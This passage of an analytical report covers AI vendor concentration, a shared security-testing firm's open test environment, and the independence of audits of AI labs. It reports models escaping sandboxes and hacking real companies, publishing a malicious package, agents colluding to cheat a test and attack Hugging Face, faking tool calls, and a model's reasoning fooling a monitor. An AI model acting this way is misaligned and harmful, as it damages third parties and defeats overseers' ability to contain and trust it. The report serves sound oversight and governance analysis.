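The graded rule still gives some guidance here, because people usually know more about what an agent can reach, and whether they could undo the damage, than about how likely the agent is to misbehave. An engineer can check whether a sandbox has an internet connection without estimating the chance that an agent will misuse it. But when the possible harm is enormous and the chance is unknown, people still have to judge for themselves how long to wait, and the company that loses money during the delay has a strong reason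 to decide that the risk is small.

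## What happens when many deployers depend on the same few vendors

The worked example in the previous section dealt with one deployer at a time, but many deployers rent their models and sandboxes from the same few vendors. One fault can therefore hurt all of them at once, and one vendor's decision can leave all of them without a service. Each deployer may judge its own risk correctly while nobody manages the risk they share.

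### How concentrated each layer is

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of agents on the market. It covers 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then kept those that could do most of a task alone, plan towards a broad goal, change things through tools and handle vague instructions. Each agent also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills, suited to general work and important by some measure, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

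Thirteen of the 30 agents are business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, 12 are chat products or general-purpose tools such as Claude Code, and five operate a browser or a whole device. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, mostly from public documents, and a second researcher checked every entry. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

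Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all of the 30 agents in the Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. That may be a slight overstatement, because five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China, and they also found that Chinese developers run their own models. The Index counts products rather than users, so it doesn't show market shares. But a fault in one of these model families would affect many products that buyers see as unrelated.

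Buyers would struggle to trace such links further. The Index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 (56%). The share was highest for business platforms, at 66%. Only nine agents had any documented sandboxing, most of them developer tools or browser agents. The makers of seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but no sandbox. Some of these platforms may well have an undocumented sandbox, but a company that buys two of them can't find out whether both rely on the same isolation software.

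*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) describes a market in which four companies that run models supply thousands of developers and deployers. The study examines 20 ways to govern a model while it is in use and checks which of them Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI already offer. Ansari assumes the market is concentrated without measuring it, and doesn't include Microsoft among the vendors.

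The four also overlap, because Vertex AI hosts Anthropic's models as well as Google's. A deployer that buys Claude from Anthropic and keeps Claude on Vertex AI as a backup depends on the same model under both contracts.

In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British customers' spending on rented cloud infrastructure, the layer beneath agent services. Those figures cover every use of the cloud, so the shares for AI agents could be quite different.

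Sandboxes are the most varied layer. Of Ansari's four vendors, only OpenAI offers its own sandbox as a finished part of its platform, and the others mostly leave customers to build one. But sandboxes from different companies often share parts, so a flaw in one part, such as the container software runc, can affect several products at once.

### One tester and four laboratories

None of these figures would have revealed the shared dependency that caused the most trouble in 2026, which was on Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. At least four AI laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) used its test environments. Irregular is tiny compared with those laboratories, with a reported valuation of $450 million when it raised money in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery.

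Many of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target computer to retrieve hidden information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one in which the model helps a malicious employee get access to a company's production database. Irregular invented the company's name and gave the model the target's internal addresses. But the name matched a real website, and the environment was connected to the internet when the laboratories believed it wasn't. In a handful of runs, models left the simulation and attacked the real site.

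Anthropic found the problem first. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which took place over six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose name matched the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
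- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

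Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims. Neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic had missed some transcripts in its first search, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests that the same partner had built.

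The other laboratories had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Meta gave a similar account, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes how Gemini broke into three companies in May. Gemini guessed a password at the company whose name matched the target's, and got into the other two with credentials it found in public repositories.

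These rivals have their own models and security staff, but they all relied on the same company to seal the test environment. Anthropic accepts that someone should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began. The earliest known incident was in January, and the open connection went unnoticed until late July.

Part of the reason is that the break-ins were rare. Irregular says they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a laboratory that ran a hypothetical 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one break-in. If four laboratories used simulations with the same fault and each ran 5,000, the chance of a break-in at one or more of them would be 86%.

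Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. He is right if the purpose is to count the harm, since each victim had its own systems to repair, but Irregular's post gave no total.

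Models also behaved differently when given the same open connection. Google says Gemini stopped each time it realised it had entered a real system, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. When Anthropic recreated a test of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Using a variety of models therefore gives some protection when the environment fails. Sealing the environment would have given much more protection, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents.

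### What a shared vendor does to the odds

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why sharing a vendor can make each firm safer and still make a disaster more likely.

Suppose ten firms each run their own controls, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the expected number is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 a year. The chance that exactly *k* firms fail is

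C(10, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* firms out of ten. For five firms this comes to 252 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵, or 0.0061%. Adding the chances for six to ten firms barely changes it, so the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 0.006%.

Now suppose all ten firms move to one vendor, which is better at security and has a 1% chance of failure. Each firm's risk falls to a fifth of what it was, and the expected number of failures falls from 0.5 to 0.1. But if the vendor fails, all ten firms fail, so there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. This makes a failure that hits at least five firms more than 150 times as likely as before.

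Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the damage adds up. If ten failures do ten times the damage of one, the single vendor is clearly better. They could easily do more, because the firms would compete for the same specialists to repair their systems, and their customers would have nowhere else to go. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that two failures together do four times the damage of one.

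| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that five or more fail | Chance that all ten fail | Expected damage (one failure alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems, 5% each | 0.5 | 0.006% | Practically zero | 0.725 |
| One vendor, 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Two independent vendors, 1% each, with five firms apiece | 0.1 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.505 |

On this assumption, the single vendor causes more expected damage than ten mediocre systems. Its chance of failure would have to be below 0.725% to cause less. Splitting the firms between two vendors roughly doubles the chance that five fail together, but it nearly halves the expected damage because all ten seldom fail at once.

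The first row is too optimistic because firms that run their own controls often use the same kernel or container software, so their failures aren't fully independent. The second row is too pessimistic about some faults. For example, Irregular's customers all had the same faulty environment, but only a tiny share of their tests ended in a break-in.

No single firm has much reason to prevent the concentration. A firm that moves to the shared vendor cuts its own risk from 5% to 1%, while the extra danger of a joint failure falls mostly on other firms and the public. The deployer in the previous section's example had a similar incentive, but here the choice that adds to everyone's risk looks like good security practice.

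### Whether large vendors protect customers better

The calculation assumed that the vendor was five times safer. A vendor with many customers may be safer because it sees more attacks, can use what it learns from one customer to protect the others, and has to fix each flaw only once. A small deployer may not know that it needs a fix.

The Irregular incidents partly support this. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular's statement that it had notified all the relevant laboratories by the end of July. Irregular also says it fixed the fault before Anthropic made it public on 30 July. If each laboratory had built its own faulty environment, each would have had to find its own mistake. PyPI's security systems, which protect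 a very large number of users, removed the malicious package automatically, but only after it had run on 15 computers.

Large vendors also document their safety work better. In the Index, Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields, and the only three agents with documented outside testing came from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is evidence of openness more than of security, but buyers can at least check published claims.

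The argument is weakest where it assumes that a vendor that sees more attacks will recognise them. Irregular's business is testing models, yet it missed the open connection for months. The company says that its tests consist of attacks, so its logs are full of suspicious activity and a real break-in looks much like a test. The difficulty is real, but as Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record, dealing with it is essentially the job that Irregular's customers were paying for.

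A public body with far fewer clients caught a similar problem sooner. On 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them went beyond what it had authorised. According to OpenAI, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The two cases aren't a fair comparison, because AISI knew the connection was open and had reason to watch it, but they suggest that good monitoring matters more than the number of customers.

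A vendor's monitor can also miss the same kind of incident for every customer. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the records of its incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. If thousands of customers relied on that monitor alone, the same reasoning could defeat it for all of them.

This evidence suggests that a large vendor can quickly repair a fault for everyone once somebody has found it. It is much less clear that a large vendor finds faults sooner, and in Irregular's case a customer found the fault.

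### The power to cut off a customer

A vendor can also take a service away deliberately. All four vendors in Ansari's study have procedures for limiting or ending access. Anthropic's policy runs from slowing a customer's service to suspending and finally terminating it. OpenAI gives notice, by email and on a public page, before it retires a model. Google can withdraw consent to use certain advanced models, including some Anthropic models that it hosts.

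Society has good reason to want vendors to have this power. If a customer uses an agent to attack other people's systems, the vendor may be the only party that can stop it within minutes. But vendors can use it just as easily for commercial purposes, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a vendor acted to prevent harm or for commercial reasons.

OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access to its models would also affect Cursor's customers. Cursor's coding agent competes with OpenAI's Codex. Companies whose programmers use OpenAI's models through Cursor would lose that option because of a dispute they had no part in. They could choose another model within Cursor or move to Codex, which would gain OpenAI a customer.

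Some deployers would have less choice of model provider. The business software company HubSpot offers a tool called Breeze for building agents, and Staufer and colleagues found that it supports only OpenAI's models. A shop that builds a customer-service agent with Breeze has a contract with HubSpot but depends on OpenAI, with which it may have no contract. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let the user choose among several model providers. Even with those agents, the deployer should test again after switching models, because two models can behave very differently with the same tools and instructions.

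Contracts could limit how vendors use this power commercially without weakening its use for safety. A vendor could keep the right to suspend a customer immediately for dangerous conduct, but owe a customer it drops for any other reason several months' notice, a written reason and time to export their data. Large customers can probably negotiate such terms already, but a small firm that accepts the standard contract on a website can't.

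Deployers can best protect themselves against a model being withdrawn by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines. Many companies get such models from Hugging Face, which NVIDIA has bought. Besides its chips, OpenShell and Sentry, NVIDIA now owns a main source of the models that let deployers do without the big vendors.

Regulators reviewing any merger would have to consider whether NVIDIA could gain by treating rivals worse. It would gain little by blocking downloads, because people who already have a copy of an open model can keep using it and host it elsewhere. It could more easily favour its own products in less visible ways, such as making models on the site work best with NVIDIA chips or offering OpenShell as the default sandbox. A commitment to keep the site open would need to cover defaults and technical support as well as access.

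The purchase may also make it harder for Hugging Face's chief executive to speak freely about AI laboratories, because the buyer sells them chips. The chief executive pressed OpenAI to release its agents' traces.

### What ties a deployer to its vendor

Being cut off by a vendor would matter less if deployers could easily switch to another. Suppose the factory from the earlier sections has run its purchasing agent on one vendor's platform for two years and now wants to move. Four things that have built up in that time make moving harder.

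| What has built up | Why it is hard to move | What the factory could keep for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, such as notes on which suppliers deliver late | The notes may be in a format that only the vendor's harness can use | A plain-text copy |
| Identity, such as accounts, keys and recognition by suppliers' websites | Other companies' systems may recognise only the old agent | Accounts in the factory's own name, with keys that it can reissue |
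| Policies, such as the EUR 5,000 limit | Each vendor expresses rules in its own way | Its own policy engine |
| Logs of past orders and approvals | Vendors record different details, and the old log may stay behind | A continuous export |

Memory is the hardest of these to judge. The notes are valuable because they have built up over time, and a deployer would lose some of that value under any arrangement if a new model used them less well. The vendor adds to that loss only when it won't export the notes in a format other software can read.

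The need to verify an agent's identity could tie deployers to their vendors more closely than it does now. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. If suppliers began to admit only agents they could verify, the factory might have to choose a vendor whose agents its suppliers recognised.

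Ansari gives the best evidence on policies and logs. All four vendors filter their models' output, but in different ways. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers, OpenAI offers a free service that the customer's software has to call separately, and Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds in each of four categories of harm. A firm that moved from Google to Anthropic could not carry over the thresholds it had tuned, and would have to work out which of its rules Anthropic's filter already covered.

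The records also depend on the vendor. Anthropic lets customers choose among three ways of displaying a model's reasoning, while OpenAI provides only summaries. Two of the four vendors, Anthropic and Google, sign tool calls cryptographically. If the factory switched vendors in June, an auditor reviewing the whole year would have two sets of records with different contents and different protection against tampering.

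A deployer that uses a model through a cloud platform may have to accept the platform's rules as well as the model maker's. For certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days, whatever the model's maker does with its own records. Ansari notes that the deployer can neither configure nor appeal the platform's rules.

### Standards, second suppliers and competition law

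Open standards have made the most progress in connecting agents to tools. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support MCP, so the factory could probably connect its purchasing system to a new agent without rebuilding the connection. Only six support Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together, and all six are business platforms. Staufer and colleagues add that vendors often promote their own connectors over open MCP servers, which would bring back some of the lock-in.

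Neither standard moves an agent's memory, policies or logs. The formats for receipts and policy checks described earlier would help with some of this, but they are still drafts or specifications that vendors don't have to follow. A standard can also become a shared weakness if everyone uses the same software to implement it. It is safer for several developers to implement it independently, so that a bug in one implementation doesn't affect everyone.

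A second supplier helps most with outages and refusals, because the deployer notices the problem and can switch. It helps much less with a data breach, which has usually done its damage before anyone reacts. The second supplier also has to be independent of the first, so the deployer should check whether the two share a model, a cloud or a testing company. The gaps in the Index suggest that the deployer would have to ask the vendors directly. An untested backup is unreliable, so the deployer should send it some real work every month. This costs money and gives a second company access to the deployer's data and credentials.

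An open-weight model on the deployer's own machines makes a good backup against refusal. According to Ansari's analysis, the drawback is that no platform monitors it. A deployer that switched to one in an emergency would lose the vendor's safeguards when its own staff were already busy.

The most direct remedy for shared testers is to check the environment instead of trusting the supplier's description. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* newly requires cyber evaluations, including those run by outside companies, to take place by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and someone must verify the configuration before each evaluation. If Irregular applies these rules to all its customers, they will also protect Anthropic's rivals. Customers would also benefit from a contract term, proposed by SC Media, requiring a tester to warn them about a serious fault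 even if it came to light in another customer's test.

The EU's Data Act, whose main provisions took effect in September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. As adopted, it limits the notice period to two months, normally gives the old provider 30 days to complete the move, and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. Customers can also take their data with them, which for the factory should include the order logs and probably the agent's notes. But the provider may withhold data about the internal workings of its service if releasing it would expose trade secrets, and a vendor could argue that this exception covers how it organises an agent's memory. The Act also can't ensure that the old vendor's settings will work in a new vendor's filter.

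Competition authorities have focused on the largest cloud providers. The CMA's 2025 decision recommended that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on how they treat customers and rivals. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which would impose similar duties. Such rules could make it cheaper for customers to leave a dominant cloud and harder for its owner to favour its own AI products.

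They would do little about a company like Irregular, which was too small to interest a competition authority and had no obvious power over its customers. It could cause a shared failure only because several laboratories relied on the same environment without checking it. To find other companies like it, a regulator would have to ask vendors which suppliers they depend on, however small, and look for suppliers that several vendors name.

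## How independent the audits of agent infrastructure are

A vendor's list of suppliers, its logs and its account of an incident are of little use to a regulator unless someone outside the company can check them. AI companies have invited more outside reviewers since the attack on Hugging Face, but they still choose the reviewers and set most of the terms.

Suppose a company says that no agent left its sandbox during a test. To be able to contradict it, an auditor needs:

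1. complete records, because a company that chooses which logs to hand over can leave out the run in which an agent escaped;
2. freedom to choose the scope, because an auditor limited to one week can't report an escape from the week before;
3. technical skill, because the evidence may be a few lines in a very long transcript;
4. the right to publish, because customers and victims can't act on a finding that the company keeps to itself;
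5. income that doesn't depend on the result, because an auditor who fears losing the next contract has a reason to go easy.

### The review of OpenAI's July incident

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the review in detail, as well as its results. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had worked together to cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

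OpenAI released its own report on the same day. It covers a longer period, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it contains no code, none of the real messages agents exchanged and no copy of their instructions. The review quotes many of the messages. It also shows that agents were told to use only one specified flaw, so they were breaking an explicit rule.

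At first, the reviewers had only incomplete records, all selected by OpenAI. It gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. To find out what was missing, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the reviewers could trace only three of them to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

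It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search that the reviewers could inspect. This time the reviewers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them. They could check this only because they had two records of the same events. With the transcripts alone, they would have struggled to tell that most were missing.

Complete records can still be false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked tool calls as small experiments. Before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had also gained control of the computers that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out. Depositing hashes of the board with an outsider as the agents ran would have settled whether they did.

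Scope was the review's weakest point. OpenAI set the period to start on 26 June, when an agent gained administrator control of the internal package service, and to end on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended. But nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's rebuild of the package service on 6 July had erased the earlier messages, and OpenAI gave the reviewers only one transcript from before the rebuild.

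These dates suit an investigation of the attack itself, but they leave out the message boards that agents had used since May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The reviewers also had to keep to seven agreed questions. They could not examine:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances;
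- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked.

The review therefore audited what the agents did and barely examined the infrastructure that was supposed to contain them. The question about a wider pattern has since become more pressing. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

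The reviewers had only six days on OpenAI's premises, though METR itself had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. They could not read more than a thousand long transcripts in that time, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. Its analysis sometimes reflected the agents' point of view. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit harmful code.

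The reviewers could not rule out that the model had lied to them. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's premises, would have been a useful cross-check. The reviewers also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the review. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The reviewers could tell readers whether these cuts mattered, and they said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked a redaction.

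METR took no payment, although the reviewers used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* describes the same policy for its other evaluations. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and a company that disliked a report could decide not to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that they worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An auditor with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider that risk when writing its report.

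### Evaluators inside the companies

The July review began after the damage, but in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access, which is that evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. That could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

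On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
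| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Limited access so far; Anthropic pays for the work |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate assessment of monitoring is planned | The first assessment covers one training run |
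| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | OpenAI selects which staff Apollo can interview |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

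METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to passing the five tests. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms are a concession, because both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication.

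METR's six-person team is small for a company of that size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who can draw on decades of practice. METR's team will have to choose what to read, so readers will need to know what it skipped.

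OpenAI's terms are tighter, especially on talking to staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee outside the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

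A researcher complains in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. The restriction is still serious because OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert in June and let the tests continue, and their messages may be the best evidence of why. An auditor who sees only the agents' transcripts can learn what the agents did, but not which people knew about it.

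Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who believe the two former employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

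Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what evaluators examine. Mowshowitz is pleased that the assessments are happening but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Both criticisms are fair, although METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. OpenAI accepts that this scope is narrower than what METR proposed.

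Two of the arrangements are hard to call audits. Goodfire will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, which is useful but gives Goodfire a stake in the result. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but evaluators can also profit from a client's success in other ways.

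### Testers that run their own environments

A company that runs tests on its own infrastructure is also an operator, and somebody needs to audit it. Irregular had the skill to test its customers' models, but it controlled the test environment, which turned out to be open to the internet, and it depended on those customers for income.

Faults like this may come to light long after a test. SC Media proposes a contract right for such cases. If a testing company discovered a serious fault, a customer could require it to compare all of that customer's past tests with the faulty configuration and report which ones had used it. The company could do this reliably only if it had kept a record of each run at the time, containing:

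- the version of the test environment or harness;
- the network rules actually in force;
- the list of targets;
- the model, and which of its safeguards were on;
- whether the customer shared the environment with others;
- the date, and a reference to the stored evidence.

As an invented example, suppose a laboratory ran 3,000 tests in March, and in September the testing company finds that version 12 of its environment had an open internet connection. The laboratory might search the records and find that 400 of the tests used version 12. It could then examine those 400 for attacks on real targets and warn any victims. Without the records, staff would have to work out what happened from whatever logs remained, and someone might have changed a setting without noting which tests it affected.

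The entry for network rules is the easiest to get wrong. A record of what Irregular's customers believed about the internet connection would have contained the same mistake. It would be safer for the software to try to reach an outside address at the start of each run and record the result. The company also has to keep the records long enough. The fault at Irregular stayed hidden for roughly six months, so a company that deleted its records after 90 days would have been unable to answer questions about the earlier runs.

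The testing company would still hold the record that could be used as evidence against it, so it should send each customer a copy as soon as a run ends.

### When a laboratory owns the testing tool

According to Uchibeke, OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI agents, in March 2026. Such tools put an agent through hostile scenarios and score its responses. A deployer that runs one on its own agent can keep the records and decide what to test. But the tool's standard scenarios influence which weaknesses the deployer finds, and OpenAI sells some of the models that deployers may want to compare.

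If a deployer used Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's, OpenAI would benefit from test scenarios that its own model handled well. Uchibeke does not report any such bias. Bias could arise unintentionally, because developers tend to write tests for failures they have seen, and OpenAI's staff see their own models most. A deployer can reduce the risk by adding scenarios from its own work and repeating important comparisons with a tool from a company that sells no models.

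These tools also test the agent more than the execution layer. A good score shows that the agent behaved well in the tested scenarios, but it is little evidence that the sandbox would contain the agent if it behaved badly.

### What company accounts can teach

Accounting had similar conflicts of interest. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other work than for the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of listed American companies from keeping a client's books, designing its financial systems or running its internal audit. It also made auditors answer to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers whose work they check.

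Under a similar rule, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and running a joint business with it. Goodfire could help OpenAI debug its training or audit the result, but not both. OpenAI's protocols for its evaluators already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also draws on auditing in other industries, and proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims and publish the results.

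The comparison with financial audits is weaker on evidence. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but often nobody outside an AI company has a record of what an agent did in its sandbox. Auditors of sandboxes and agent logs also lack the detailed standards that accountants follow.

Financial auditors also have more bargaining power than AI evaluators. A listed company must have its accounts audited every year, and if it drops a critical auditor, it must find another and disclose the change. An AI company that dislikes its evaluators can usually stop inviting them. Separating auditing from consulting would not change this.

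### Access without control over the findings

Vendors can object that nobody else understands their systems well enough to audit them, and the July review partly supports this. The reviewers needed help from nine OpenAI researchers, and they mistook part of one agent's name for a project phase until their third visit. An engineer who had built the system would probably have made fewer such mistakes.

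But people who know a system well can still miss its faults or decide to accept them. OpenAI's staff let the July tests go ahead despite several warnings, and outside reviewers showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was missing most of the relevant activity. Auditors need the vendor's knowledge, but they can get it by questioning its engineers and using its tools, without having the vendor write the conclusions.

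Auditors can reasonably accept some restrictions in exchange for this access. A vendor may have to withhold passwords, customers' data or the design of a model, and it should be able to correct factual errors in a draft. It also needs time to repair a dangerous flaw before anyone publishes it. OpenAI has made this one of its principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A fixed deadline would keep the vendor from using repairs as an excuse to delay a report indefinitely.

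None of this requires control over the findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. The auditor should also be free to explain how a redaction weakens the evidence, as Apollo can at OpenAI. Otherwise a company could leave an unfavourable conclusion in place but remove all the evidence for it.

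A vendor can also influence the findings by choosing the dates, the transcripts or the people to interview. The auditor should make those choices, or at least be able to check them against a second source, as the July reviewers did with the message board. A law requiring audits could guarantee these rights and stop a company from ending an audit it disliked. But if the law let the company pick both the auditor and the questions, audits would become more common but not much more independent.
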